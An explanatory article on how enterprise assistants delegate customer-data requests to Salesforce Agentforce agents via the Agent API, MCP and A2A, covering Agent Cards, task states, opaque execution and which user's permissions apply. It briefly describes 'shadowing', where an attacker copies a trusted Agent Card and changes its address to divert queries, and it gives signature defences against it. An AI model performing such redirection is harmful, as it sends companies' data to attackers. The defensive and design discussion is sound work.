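# Delegating enterprise data requests to outside AI agents such as Salesforce Agentforce

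## What it means to ask an outside agent for customer data

Many companies give their staff an AI assistant that answers questions about the business. The customer records it needs are often on another firm's platform, which may have its own AI agents. The company's assistant can then send one of those agents a request in ordinary language. The other agent works out which records the request concerns, looks them up and replies in text. The agent that sends the request is the calling agent, and the one that receives it, on a system the sender's organisation does not operate, is the called agent.

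Salesforce's customers use its Agentforce platform to build agents that work on their own customer records. ServiceNow and Microsoft sell comparable products.

### Agents, orgs and permissions

In a guide for software architects, Salesforce defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and takes actions to achieve specific goals. Current products do the reading and planning with a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a great deal of text to follow instructions in ordinary language. An agent can also act on what it reads, for instance by looking up an order or opening a support case.

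A customer relationship management system (CRM) is the database in which a company keeps records of its customers, deals and support cases. In Salesforce, an account is usually a customer company, a contact is a person who works there, and a case is a reported problem. Each company that buys Salesforce gets its own org, a separate instance with its own data, users and permissions. *How to Choose Your Agentforce Interoperability Architecture*, a guide by Anand, Basi and colleagues from the Agentforce product team, lists this separation as the first limit on a single agent, which cannot reach data, workflows or permissions in another org.

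Programs have traditionally communicated across such boundaries through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that one program accepts from another, each with a prescribed form and a predictable reply. A badly formed request gets an error because the receiving program does not try to interpret it.

Access control begins with authentication, which establishes who is making a request, by a password or by a token, a digital credential sent with the request. Authorization then determines what that person or program may do. A payroll clerk and an engineer may both authenticate to the same network, but only the clerk is authorized to see salary data. Under the principle of least privilege, security staff try to give each person or program only the access that the job needs, to limit the harm from a mistake or a stolen password.

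### Dana's question

In this invented example, Dana is a sales manager who runs the northern region of a company that sells software on annual contracts. The company's Salesforce org holds 40,000 accounts. Dana's login opens only 1,200 of them, or 3%, because the company lets regional managers see only the accounts they manage.

An employee asks her company's assistant which northern accounts may not renew. The IT department built the assistant outside Salesforce, and the assistant holds no customer records, so it passes the question to an Agentforce agent in the company's Salesforce org. That agent replies with a short list and a sentence or two of explanation.

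The question is ambiguous. "Northern" could refer to Dana's sales territory, the customer's billing address or the place where people use the software. "May not renew" is a judgement, and one manager would look for contracts that end soon with no new quote, while another would look for complaints or falling use. Before a computer can produce a list, a person or program has to turn the words into a condition that each record either meets or fails.

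### Who picks the records

The oldest way to get Dana her list is a fixed API query. A developer at her company writes a query for every account in the North region that has no signed renewal and whose contract ends within 90 days, then puts it behind a button. The query is the same each time anyone presses the button, so the developer has chosen which records Dana gets, perhaps months before she wanted them. Her colleagues can read the query's conditions, argue about them and change them. But Dana can only get an answer to the question the developer foresaw.

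With a named tool, the calling agent makes part of the choice. Such tools usually follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent call named tools on another system. The company could offer a tool for finding expiring accounts, with a short description and two inputs, a region and a number of days. The assistant's language model reads Dana's question, picks that tool from its list and fills in "North" and "90". The tool's author decided in advance what happens to those values. The assistant gets rows of data back and then itself judges which customers look likely to leave. It may judge badly, but the interpretation happens in software the company chose, and the company can log the exact values that went out.

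The assistant can instead send the sentence itself, typically over the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets one agent give a task to another. An Agentforce agent consists of subagents, each responsible for one area such as billing, and each subagent has a list of actions, the prepared operations it can run. Anand and colleagues describe every Agentforce agent as running its own LLM reasoning loop. In that loop, the called agent decides what "may not renew" means and chooses a subagent and actions, and so picks the records. It can use only the actions its builders supplied, and only within the permissions of its running user, the account it runs under.

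How much the model decides for itself depends on how the builders set up the agent. Salesforce's Agent Script lets them fix the order of steps in advance. If the only relevant action runs the developer's 90-day query, Dana's request returns much the same list as the button would have. If the actions accept open-ended searches across all accounts, the model has a great deal of latitude. The calling agent has no reliable way to tell which of these it is dealing with. It can read the Agent Card, the description that an A2A agent publishes of itself. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists the card's 14 fields, which include a name, a free-text description, a list of skills and the login methods. There is no field for the condition that a skill applies to the data.

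Some engineers think the whole point of asking an outside agent is to let it interpret the data. Eon, a cloud data company, uses both MCP and A2A, and chooses between them according to who should decide what the answer means. Its engineering team explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that an MCP server returns rows for the caller to interpret, whereas Eon's own data agent decides which tables to join and even what the metric is. That agent holds the definitions that Eon's customers have agreed on internally. A general assistant given only the rows would have to guess the meaning of a term such as "active customer", which can legitimately differ by team and region.

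The protocol doesn't determine which agent picks the records, however. Salesforce also lets outside platforms reach an Agentforce agent through MCP, so Microsoft Copilot, for example, can call it as a tool. Anand and colleagues advise using MCP when designers model the remote capability as a tool and A2A when they model it as a collaborating agent. By that rule, Copilot is making a tool call. But if the tool's input is Dana's sentence, the called agent picks the records just as it would over A2A. To find out which agent makes that choice, a company has to look at what the call contains. The called agent has little to interpret if it receives a region and a number of days, but a free-text question leaves it to decide nearly everything.

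### The company's own org and a partner's org

So far we have looked at the own-org case, in which Dana's question stays inside her company's org. The company's administrators create the user accounts, decide which records each account can open, and build the agent with its instructions and actions. Salesforce runs the platform on which the agent reasons. If the agent reaches accounts it shouldn't, the company can block its access to them. If it interprets "northern" oddly, the company can rewrite the instructions or supply a narrower action, but then has to test whether the change worked.

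Suppose Dana's company sells part of its northern business through a distributor, which keeps those customers' records in its own Salesforce org. Dana wants to know which of them may not renew, so her assistant asks the distributor's Agentforce agent. In this partner-org case, her company controls neither the agent's permissions nor its reasoning. The distributor's administrators decide which records the agent can open and how it should treat an outside request, and they can change both without telling anyone. The figures of 40,000 and 1,200 don't apply, since they describe a different org, and Dana has no login at the distributor that could serve as a limit. Her company still controls the text it sends and how it uses the reply, and it has whatever terms the two firms have put in a contract.

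In CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), Kevin Paige, chief information security officer of C1.ai, compares the MCP and A2A protocols to a telephone line. He says they connect an agent to its tools and to other agents, but neither settles who has the right to place the call.

Many of Salesforce's bigger customers run several orgs, for different countries or business units, and an agent in one may need an answer from another. Salesforce supports this, but if agent A delegates a task to agent B, B may not pass it on to agent C. This still belongs to the own-org case because one company owns all the orgs and can set the permissions in each. However, different teams may administer the orgs, and a person's account in one may not match their account in another. Anand and colleagues list matching these identities among the design's difficulties.

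The same distinction applies on other vendors' platforms. On ServiceNow, for example, an agent in the company's own instance corresponds to the own-org case, and one in a supplier's instance to the partner case.

### Why companies do it

The most common reason to ask an outside agent for customer data is to reuse the business logic a company has already built into its CRM, such as how it calculates renewal risk, which discounts need approval, and when a case counts as urgent. Copying that logic into the assistant would cost money, and the copy would soon differ from the original. Anand and colleagues give reuse of Salesforce logic without duplication as the main advantage of letting outside platforms call Agentforce. Reusing the agents themselves also avoids duplicate work. Smith (2026), in *One Agent, Every Channel*, observes that most agents are still available in only one place, and that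 making one reachable by other agents usually means rebuilding the integration from scratch. A standard protocol saves some of that work.

Companies also want their staff to have a single place to ask for data. Dana would rather ask everything in one window than learn which system holds what. Salesforce has started selling products that meet this demand. In September 2026 it launched AIforce, which, according to The Indian Express' *From new AI CRM model to Air India team-up* (2026), lets customers use their Salesforce data, workflows and permissions in other AI interfaces such as Claude and Slack. In December it introduced prices for access through outside AI tools. Eligible editions include capacity for personal agents that act for individual users, according to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Much of this runs through APIs and named tools, so a company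 can give its staff a single interface without sending natural-language requests to another agent.

Builders also delegate for engineering reasons. An LLM that carries too many instructions and too much conversation history starts to ignore its core rules, so builders split the work among specialized agents. Eon moved one agent out of its main assistant because that agent holds production credentials that the assistant shouldn't have. This follows the principle of least privilege and is a fair security argument for delegation. The necessary expertise can also be in another vendor's product. In September 2026, Salesforce and Siemens announced a link between Agentforce and Siemens' Teamcenter software. The companies say a service technician could use it to identify the right spare parts for a given serial number before the first visit.

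### How common it is

Calls to named tools appear to be much more common than requests from one agent to another, but the evidence is patchy. In July 2026, TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards* described one consultancy, Emerton Data, as using MCP heavily and A2A much less so far. Matthias Zieger, a field technology chief at the software company Digital.ai, told the same reporter that big enterprises are still in the very early phases and looking for single use cases.

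Newer figures suggest the same thing. On 2 December 2026 Salesforce told investors that weekly calls to its MCP servers had grown more than sixfold in a quarter. The growth rate doesn't show how many calls there were. An MCP call can also go to either a record lookup or an Agentforce agent, so an unknown share of the calls may be requests written in ordinary language.

Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* reports similar figures for the two protocols, with 40% of respondents naming A2A and 39% naming MCP. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 1,050 IT leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in October and November 2025. But the question included protocols that respondents were only planning to support, and two lesser-known protocols scored 43% each, which would be hard to explain if the answers reflected actual traffic. The more telling result is that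 these organisations had 12 agents on average and that half of the agents worked in isolation. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations supporting A2A, which the foundation hosts, but this is also weak evidence of how often anyone uses the protocol.

Surveys of actual deployment give lower numbers. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior leaders of US businesses between April and June 2026 and found that only 15% had several agents working together at scale, while 42% were still testing small numbers of them (News Anyway, *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026). Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries, and 9% reported having agents that can safely coordinate work across different enterprise applications (Sostav, *Только 10%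 компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*). Neither survey measures requests to an outside agent separately, and the share of businesses making them is presumably smaller still.

Agentforce had about $1.2 billion in annual recurring revenue by August 2026. But the bank TD Cowen called adoption "subdued" after surveying Salesforce's partners, a third of whom saw strong interest among customers, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*.

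The partner-org case has the least evidence. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains for public A2A Agent Cards and found 310 valid ones, roughly one for every 116,000 domains. Two firms that connect their agents under a contract don't need to publish a card, so private links could be far more numerous. Still, Salesforce's own researchers describe such exchanges as something to come. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published on 4 December, opens with a personal assistant contacting the sales agents of three car dealerships "in the near future".

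## How a request reaches an Agentforce agent and how the answer returns

Dana's assistant can put her question to Salesforce in four ways. It can send her sentence to an Agentforce agent through the Agent API, the A2A protocol or a hosted MCP server, and the agent then interprets it. It can also interpret the sentence itself and query records directly with Salesforce's MCP tools.

### Four ways in

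The Agent API is Salesforce's own interface for outside programs to message an agent. The assistant logs in, receives a token, opens a session, sends Dana's question and closes the session when it has the answer. Salesforce's *Agent API Session Lifecycle* explains that the agent keeps the context throughout the session, so Dana can ask "which of those are worth more than $50,000?" without the assistant resending the list.

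The assistant can also pass named values when it opens the session. In its guide to integration patterns for agents, Salesforce recommends this for facts the caller already knows, because the agent may make mistakes when extracting them from a sentence. If the agent's builders have provided a variable for sales territory, the assistant can fill in Dana's, so that "northern" is no longer ambiguous.

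According to Salesforce's *Build Custom AI Agents with Agent API*, each call times out after 120 seconds and the caller gets a general server error. An action inside the agent may wait up to 120 seconds for an outside system, so one slow lookup can use all of that time.

On the hosted MCP server, an administrator chooses an Agentforce agent, gives it a tool name and a description, and publishes it. Salesforce's developer page on this feature, *Agentforce*, describes a case close to Dana's, in which a sales rep asks ChatGPT about a customer's contract status and renewal likelihood. ChatGPT calls an Agentforce agent with access to past deals and account health, and the agent returns a summary with recommendations. The MCP server manages the agent session, so the assistant can't set session variables and has to put everything the agent needs into the tool's inputs.

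Salesforce also offers MCP tools, under the name Headless 360, for record queries, flows (automations that administrators build in a visual editor) and actions in Apex, its programming language. A record query returns only rows, while a flow or an Apex action can apply the company's own renewal formula. No Agentforce agent reads the question in either case.

An assistant may have both record tools and an agent tool. Its model chooses between them only by name and description, and Salesforce warns that the model will skip an agent with a vague description and try to answer by other means. The description an administrator enters during setup can therefore determine whether the assistant's model or the agent's model interprets Dana's question.

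Inbound A2A lets an agent on another platform hand a task to an Agentforce agent. In the integration guide, a gateway from MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration subsidiary, checks callers before they reach the agent. A company with several agents can add a broker behind the gateway, which picks the agent that best fits the task. If that agent fails, the broker tries an equivalent one, and the switch is hidden from the caller.

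The agent probably handles Dana's sentence in much the same way whichever of the three routes delivers it. Sobti's *How Agentforce Runs Secure AI Agents at 11 Million Calls Per Day* describes the Agent APIs as the only way to reach an Agentforce agent, with a login check at the edge of the platform and a permission check in Salesforce's core systems. The integration guide notes that every MCP call to an agent uses up an agent session. The route probably mainly affects what the assistant can send along with the sentence and what it gets back.

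| Route | Who interprets the question | What the assistant gets back | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent API | The Agentforce agent | Text, plus any output values from the agent's actions | In production use |
| Agentforce agent as an MCP tool | The Agentforce agent, if the assistant's model picks that tool | A tool result | Documented without a beta label in December 2026 |
| Inbound A2A | An Agentforce agent, perhaps one that a broker picked | A message, or a task with an artifact | Unclear; MuleSoft's connector was in beta in June 2026 |
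| Record tools (Headless 360) | The assistant's own model | Rows, or the output of a flow or Apex action | Offered as a standard feature, with end-user logins only |

The Agent API has the strongest evidence of general availability of the four. Sobti puts production traffic at more than 11 million agent calls a day, but that figure covers all agent traffic, not just calls from other companies' software.

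The integration guide describes the MCP server's agent tool as available out of the box, but an administrator has to set up each agent by hand, and only agents from the new Agent Script Builder qualify. The agent also runs in the context of the logged-in user. The record tools currently accept only end-user credentials, which is a problem in the partner-org case because Dana has no login at the distributor. For such callers, Salesforce suggests a custom MCP server with its own system credentials, for instance one built in MuleSoft.

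Inbound A2A has the least clear release status. Anand and colleagues explain when to use it but don't give its status. MuleSoft's connector can put an A2A interface on any existing agent, but *A2A Connector 0.2.0-BETA* still placed it under beta terms in June 2026. A company that wants to build on this route should confirm its status with Salesforce. Microsoft was no further along in May 2026, when it offered incoming A2A on its Foundry agents as a public preview and advised against production use.

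### An A2A exchange from card to artifact

A2A is designed for calls between separately built agents, so the distributor's agent is a good example. The protocol reached version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides now has the wrong field names, so the examples here use the current ones.

The exchange starts with the Agent Card. The assistant can fetch it from a fixed path on the distributor's server, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, or look it up in a catalogue, or its developers can enter it by hand. An invented card for the distributor's agent could look like this:

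```json
{
  "name": "Distributor Account Agent",
  "description": "Answers questions about customer accounts.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "(HTTPS address of the agent)",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": false, "extendedAgentCard": true},
  "securitySchemes": {
    "partnerLogin": {"httpAuthSecurityScheme": {"scheme": "Bearer"}}
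  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "renewals",
    "name": "Renewal outlook",
    "description": "Reports which customers may not renew.",
    "tags": ["contracts", "renewal"]
  }]
}
```

The `supportedInterfaces` list gives the agent's addresses in order of preference, and a calling agent uses `skills` to decide whether to send work there. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires eight of the card's 14 fields. Because `extendedAgentCard` is true here, a caller that has logged in can fetch a fuller version, so the distributor can publish a card with few details and keep the rest for its partners.

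At this point the assistant has an address, a login type and a free-text claim about renewals. Salesforce says it contributed the idea of the Agent Card to A2A, and its version included compliance tags and a Trust Score. A2A version 1.0 has no standard field for either.

API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that publish a card, but a conformant client can read the cards of only ten.

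#### Signatures on the card

In the second part of the guide, Ghumare describes shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that the caller sends its questions to the wrong place.

To guard against this, the distributor can sign the card. Its software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order, no spare spaces and the `signatures` field left out, so that both sides work on identical text. It then signs that text and a short header identifying the key and the algorithm, using a private key that only the distributor holds. The assistant's software rebuilds the standard form from the card it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the address.

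Signing is optional, and the specification only recommends that callers verify a signature. A valid signature proves only that the holder of some key signed the card. The header may include an address for fetching the public key, and an attacker could put the address of their own key there. The assistant's developers therefore need to get the distributor's key from a source they already trust. Even then, as Ghumare points out, they have to decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. A signature also can't show that the agent does what its `skills` describe.

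#### Login and message

The two companies arrange the login outside A2A. The card gives the login method, and the assistant attaches its credentials to every request, as it would with an ordinary web API. The distributor's server must check them each time, but the distributor's own policies determine what the login allows. The specification is inconsistent about which field on the card declares that a login is required. Its table of fields lists `securityRequirements`, while its sample card uses `security`.

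The assistant then sends the question:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-001",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{"text": "Which northern accounts may not renew?"}]
  },
  "configuration": {
    "acceptedOutputModes": ["application/json", "text/plain"]
  }
}
```

A part can hold text, a file, a link or structured data. The `acceptedOutputModes` list gives the formats the assistant can accept, and the agent should take it into account. No field specifies the operation, so the called agent must infer it from the sentence alone.

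Each request also needs a header with the protocol version. Without one, the server assumes version 0.3, which preceded 1.0 and uses different field names. Companies will encounter both versions for a while, since Microsoft's *Enable incoming A2A on a Foundry agent (preview)* and ServiceNow's *Integrating external AI agents* listed 0.3 as the supported version in mid-2026.

#### The task and its states

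The distributor's agent may answer at once with a message. Otherwise it creates a task, a unit of work with an ID that the assistant can use to look it up later. A task has one of nine states:

- `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED` and `TASK_STATE_WORKING` mean that the work is under way.
- `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, `TASK_STATE_FAILED`, `TASK_STATE_CANCELED` and `TASK_STATE_REJECTED` are final, and the task accepts no more messages.
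- `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` means that the agent needs more information, and `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` that it needs a credential or an approval.
- `TASK_STATE_UNSPECIFIED` is a placeholder for an unknown state.

`TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` is the task state that could help Dana most. The agent could use it to ask whether "northern" means the billing address or the sales territory, and the assistant would reply under the same task ID. But A2A doesn't require an agent to ask, so one that picks a meaning on its own and finishes the task still complies with the protocol. If the agent does ask, the assistant's model may answer without consulting Dana.

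By default, the assistant's request stays open until the task ends or the agent needs something. Ghumare thinks this default is the most likely cause when calls between agents time out at a gateway. For longer jobs, the assistant can set `returnImmediately` and then check the task from time to time, follow a live stream, or register an address for notifications. While it waits, it sees the task's state and perhaps a status message such as "checking contracts", but not which contracts the agent is checking.

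#### The artifact

An agent should return the result of a task as an artifact, which has an ID and at least one part. Dana's artifact might hold five customer names and a paragraph of explanation. A caller that asks for structured data may still get text. In one of the specification's examples, a caller requests support tickets in a given JSON layout and gets the JSON as a string inside a text part. An agent can also attach its sources to an artifact if its builders have included the optional extension for doing so.

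`TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` shows that the called agent reported success. The assistant can't tell from it whether those five customers are the right ones.

### Inside the Agentforce agent

A2A doesn't cover the work between the message and the artifact. In Agentforce, that work follows regular steps, which are easiest to trace when Dana's company built the agent in its own org. Salesforce checks the login and permissions before the agent starts. The assistant gets an error if either check fails and otherwise waits.

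The agent then picks a subagent, a module that Salesforce used to call a topic. The language model makes the choice unless the builders have fixed it in Agent Script. Dana's question might go to a subagent for renewals or, if the company never built one, to a general subagent that handles account questions and has quite different actions. The assistant doesn't see which subagent got the question.

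Next the model uses descriptions again to choose an action from that subagent's list. Salesforce tells builders to describe what an action achieves, such as creating a billing account and returning its number, because "calls the billing API" gives the model less information. Dana's subagent might have one action that finds contracts ending soon and another that finds accounts with falling use. The model also determines the inputs, such as "North" and 90 days. Salesforce warns builders never to assume that these inputs are well formed or within range, and wants each action to validate them. The assistant doesn't see the action or its inputs.

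The action now runs the record query. It may be a flow, Apex code or a call to an outside system, and it should return its data and clearly indicate whether it succeeded. The agent reads the result and decides whether it needs another action. In Salesforce's refund example, an agent looks up the order, checks that it qualifies, sends the refund to the payment system and updates the support case. If the payment step fails, the agent stops. For Dana, the agent might list the contracts that end soon and then look up recent complaints from each of those customers. The assistant doesn't see the query or the number of records it covered.

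Finally the model writes the reply, which the assistant can see. A sample reply in an April 2025 version of Salesforce's *Agent API Examples* has a `message` with the text, `result` and `citedReferences` fields, and a `planId`. The `planId` field is for an identifier, which doesn't let the assistant read the plan. Builders can set up a structured reply format, and Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data* describes how to export a full session trace. Dana's company can therefore reconstruct much of this afterwards, even though its assistant couldn't follow it at the time.

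Failures can also be hard to spot, because when a lookup fails and the agent can't recover, it explains the problem in ordinary language inside a normal response. Salesforce expects the calling software to check for this, for example by looking for an error status in the response. An assistant without such a check could mistake the explanation for the answer to Dana's question.

### Opaque execution

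A2A's designers made this lack of visibility a principle and called it opaque execution. Agents cooperate based on the capabilities they declare and the information they exchange, without having to reveal their plans, memory or tools.

Callers can't inspect the agent's plans and tools, partly to keep vendors independent of each other. The distributor can change its model, rebuild its agent or move to another vendor without breaking the assistant's code, which doesn't depend on the agent's internals. If callers could inspect plans and tools, all the vendors would first have to agree on a common format for them.

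Another reason is to protect trade secrets. The agent's instructions may contain discount rules or a formula for scoring customers, which the distributor doesn't want its trading partners to see. A full record of the agent's work could also expose customer data, since it would include accounts that the agent read but left out of the answer. Salesforce regards even the list of tools on an MCP server as sensitive and wants callers to log in before they can see it.

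The caller can't check the answer. Suppose the distributor changes its definition of an account at risk from contracts that end within 90 days to contracts that end within 60. Dana's list gets shorter, but the reply looks otherwise the same. To find out why a customer is missing, someone has to call the distributor. Technical faults are also hard to trace. Ghumare notes that a request can pass to an agent that calls further tools through a gateway, with separate monitoring at each layer. The task and context IDs help connect only the A2A part of that trail.

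People accept that ordinary APIs hide their workings, but an API's documentation normally defines what each operation returns. An A2A skill consists of a name, a description and some tags, with no formal meaning, so the caller has less to check the agent's answer against. A better defence of the principle than the comparison with APIs is that it allows agents to withhold details without requiring them to. The distributor could have its agent include the condition it used, such as "contract ends within 90 days and no open quote", in every artifact without revealing anything about its tools. Dana's company would have to ask for that, because the protocol doesn't require it.

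An Agentforce agent returns a finished answer whether the assistant reaches it through A2A, an MCP tool or the Agent API. The assistant receives the rows only when it uses the record tools.

### Chains of delegation and the choice of protocol

Opacity matters more when a request passes through several agents, and Salesforce limits such chains among its own agents. Anand and colleagues say the one-level limit between orgs is meant to prevent unpredictable chaining. Salesforce's integration guide sets the same limit inside a single org, where a main agent can hand work to other agents but they can't hand it on, because deeper chains would push delay to an "untenable rate". Salesforce calls these connected subagents, a confusing name because each is a complete agent with subagents of its own. It advises builders to connect fewer than seven so that the main agent still picks the right one. Only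 the main agent can pass a conversation to a human.

These limits apply to delegation among Agentforce agents. A2A has no such general limit, and under its specification an agent may give part of a task to another agent. An Agentforce agent can also call outside tools over MCP. When the distributor's agent answers Dana, it may have consulted a third company's system, and the artifact doesn't have to mention that.

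Under Anand and colleagues' rule, designers choose MCP if they treat the remote capability as a tool and A2A if they treat it as a collaborating agent, whether or not both sides use AI. The integration guide bases the choice on the type of caller instead. It recommends the Agent API for applications that people use and for links between systems, and the MCP server for callers that support MCP. By either rule, Dana's assistant would probably use MCP within her company's own org. A2A suits the distributor better because its agent may need hours to finish a task or may have to ask a question first.

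On its developer page, Salesforce also recommends using a flow or an Apex action when the process is deterministic. This advice may matter more to Dana's company than the choice of protocol. If the company has already agreed on what "may not renew" means, it doesn't need an agent to interpret the phrase.

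## Whose permissions the called agent uses

Before an Agentforce agent reads a record, Salesforce checks the permissions of the running user, meaning the user the agent runs as. If the agent runs as Dana, it can open the 1,200 customer accounts she manages. If it runs under a separate login that administrators created for it, it may be able to open all 40,000 and answer Dana from records she isn't allowed to see.

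### Three models and their arithmetic

The called agent's effective permissions are what it can actually read or change on a given request. Depending on the product and its settings, these are the requesting user's permissions, those of the agent's own login, or only the permissions the two share.

| Model | Effective permissions | Accounts the agent can open for Dana | Accounts among them that Dana may not see |
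|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts as the requesting user | U | 1,200 | 0 |
| The agent acts under a fixed account of its own | A | 40,000 | 38,800 |
| The agent acts within the overlap of both | U ∩ A | 1,200 | 0 |

In this example, the agent can open the same number of accounts whether it acts as Dana or within the overlap of their permissions, because its login can open every customer account that hers can. If administrators instead limited the agent's login to the 25,000 accounts with a current contract, including 1,000 of Dana's 1,200, the agent could open 1,000 accounts for her under the overlap model but still 1,200 when acting as her.

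The agent could open all 38,800 accounts, but only some of them would appear in an answer. Suppose 3,000 accounts, including all of Dana's, have a northern billing address. Her company sells annual contracts, so if the end dates fall evenly through the year, about a quarter of the contracts in any group will end within 90 days. If the agent takes "northern" to mean the billing address and runs under its own login, it would find about 750 accounts, of which about 450 belong to other managers. Under either of the other models, the same search finds about 300. With its own login, the agent would show Dana which of her colleagues' customers may leave, even though she asked an honest question and the agent interpreted it reasonably.

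Permissions also vary within a record. Salesforce's field-level security lets administrators hide individual fields from some users. Suppose each account has ten fields, and Dana's company hides one of them, margin (the profit on the account), from regional managers like her. Dana may see the other nine, so U contains 1,200 × 9 = 10,800 values. The agent's login can read all ten fields on every account, so A contains 400,000. The fixed-account model exposes 389,200 values that Dana may not see: 388,000 from accounts she can't open and 1,200 margins on her own accounts. A filter that limited the agent to Dana's accounts would still expose those 1,200 margins.

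The agent can reveal margins without displaying them. If it sorts the list by how much profit the company stands to lose, Dana can work out roughly which of her customers are the most profitable. Obsidian Security, a security vendor, recommends that companies audit access to pricing and margin fields, among other things, on an agent's first day.

A fixed account's access also tends to grow as more people use the agent. Suppose 33 managers like Dana divide nearly all of the 40,000 accounts between them, with no overlap. A has to include U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ U₃₃, which is almost the whole org, to give every manager a complete answer, but it has to lie inside U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ U₃₃, which is empty, to avoid giving any manager too much. A can meet both conditions only if all the managers have the same access. A fixed account therefore works well for questions about information everyone may read, such as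 the product catalogue, and badly for questions about renewals.

### Which user an Agentforce agent runs as

Salesforce's two main types of agent are employee agents, which help a company's own staff, and service agents, which mostly deal with its customers. Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees* says that an employee agent logs in as the person it is helping, so a manager and a junior colleague can ask the same agent and see different data. Salesforce's *Employee Agents*, written for administrators, confirms that the agent's actions also run as that person.

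A service agent normally has its own user account. Salesforce's *org create agent-user* documents the command that creates one. The new user gets a profile for agents and three standard permission sets. It has no password, so no person can log in with it. Builders then enter its name in the agent's script. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Blocks*, the script's type setting is optional and defaults to service agent, although templates fill it in automatically.

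People on Salesforce's Trailhead community disagree about what determines the running user, the user whose permissions the agent uses. One person, replying to a question from Liza, says it is the type of agent. Another, replying to VETHAPRASATH M, says it is the channel, and that the type of agent only tends to correlate with the channel. By this second account, the agent runs as the person using it whenever the channel requires a Salesforce login, and as its own user in public chat or email.

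When outside software calls a Salesforce agent through the Agent API, the `bypassUser` setting in the request that opens a session determines whose permissions the agent uses. According to Salesforce's *Get Started with the Agent API*, the agent runs as the user associated with the agent if `bypassUser` is true, and as the user associated with the token if it is false. A service agent can therefore run with a particular user's permissions if the outside assistant sends that user's token and sets `bypassUser` to false. An assistant with the same token can also set `bypassUser` to true and get the agent's permissions instead, so neither the agent's type nor the login alone determines whose permissions apply.

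Setting `bypassUser` to false does not by itself apply Dana's permissions. In Salesforce's instructions, the assistant logs in with the client credentials flow, in which software presents its own ID and secret and no person takes part. An administrator assigns the connection a "Run As" user, and the token belongs to that user. With `bypassUser` set to false, the agent runs as that user, which is another fixed account, no matter who typed the question. To get U, the assistant needs a token that Salesforce issued for Dana.

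The Run As user's permissions matter even when the agent doesn't use them. The setup instructions also give the connection a scope for managing user data via APIs. Salesforce (2026), in a guide to securing its hosted MCP servers, describes that scope as full access to the platform's APIs. Software that holds the token can therefore use the Run As user's permissions to query records directly, without going through the agent. Salesforce requires at least API Only access for this user, and a company has good reason to add very little to it.

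#### Hosted MCP servers

Salesforce's hosted MCP servers support only the requesting-user model, in which the user logs in to Salesforce and approves the connection, and each call runs with that user's object permissions, field-level security and sharing rules. Salesforce's June 2026 guide calls a shared service account an "anti-pattern", and the company had no plan at that point to allow connections without a person. In July 2026, Salesforce's rule was still that Headless 360 MCP servers "currently" accept only end-user credentials.

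Salesforce's *Headless Doesn't Mean Ungoverned* explains that if an assistant used client credentials, all its calls would run as one identity, and the company would lose both the limits on each user and the record of who asked. The article adds that permissions matter more with agents, because a traditional integration can do only what its API offers, whereas an outside agent has all of its user's access and works out for itself how to use it.

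The requesting-user model has a weakness: a person usually has much wider access than any one task requires. Salesforce's *Headless 360 MCP Server (Beta)* describes a server, in beta since July 2026, that can create users and assign permission sets as well as query records. If an administrator connects an assistant to it, the administrator's permissions include all of these actions. Salesforce advises administrators to configure the assistant to ask for approval before changing settings or deleting data.

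Salesforce tells architects to build the agent's permission set from scratch, with read access to accounts, contacts and cases if that is all the agent needs. This advice is hard to follow here because the agent runs as Dana, who needs her other permissions to do her job. Her company can't take them away from the agent without taking them away from her, unless it gives her a second login just for the assistant. The overlap model addresses this problem. Salesforce says that Agent Fabric, its product for governing agents, adds least-privilege limits on individual tool calls, which would have a similar effect for those tools.

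The guide to integration patterns also contradicts itself. In one example, a logistics partner's agent logs in with client credentials and reads a supplier's contract status with an integration user's permissions. The hosted servers don't accept that login, so the example only makes sense with the kind of custom MCP server that Salesforce suggests for such callers.

#### The running user on each route

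The rule for hosted MCP calls also covers an Agentforce agent that a company publishes as a tool. Salesforce makes no exception for service agents, so a service agent called this way probably runs as the logged-in person rather than under its own login.

For inbound A2A, Salesforce tells architects to map the outside agent's identity and delegated authority to something inside Salesforce, such as a user profile, before the agent acts. Its guide doesn't specify a running user. If the gateway maps every request from Dana's company to the same profile, all of those requests run under one fixed account, whatever type of agent answers.

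| Route | Service agent | Employee agent |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's own channels, for comparison | The agent's own login | The logged-in person |
| Agent API, `bypassUser` true | The agent's own login | Unclear, since it normally runs as a person |
| Agent API, `bypassUser` false | The token's user, who may be Dana or a Run As user | The token's user, who may be Dana or a Run As user |
| Tool on a hosted MCP server | Probably the logged-in person | The logged-in person |
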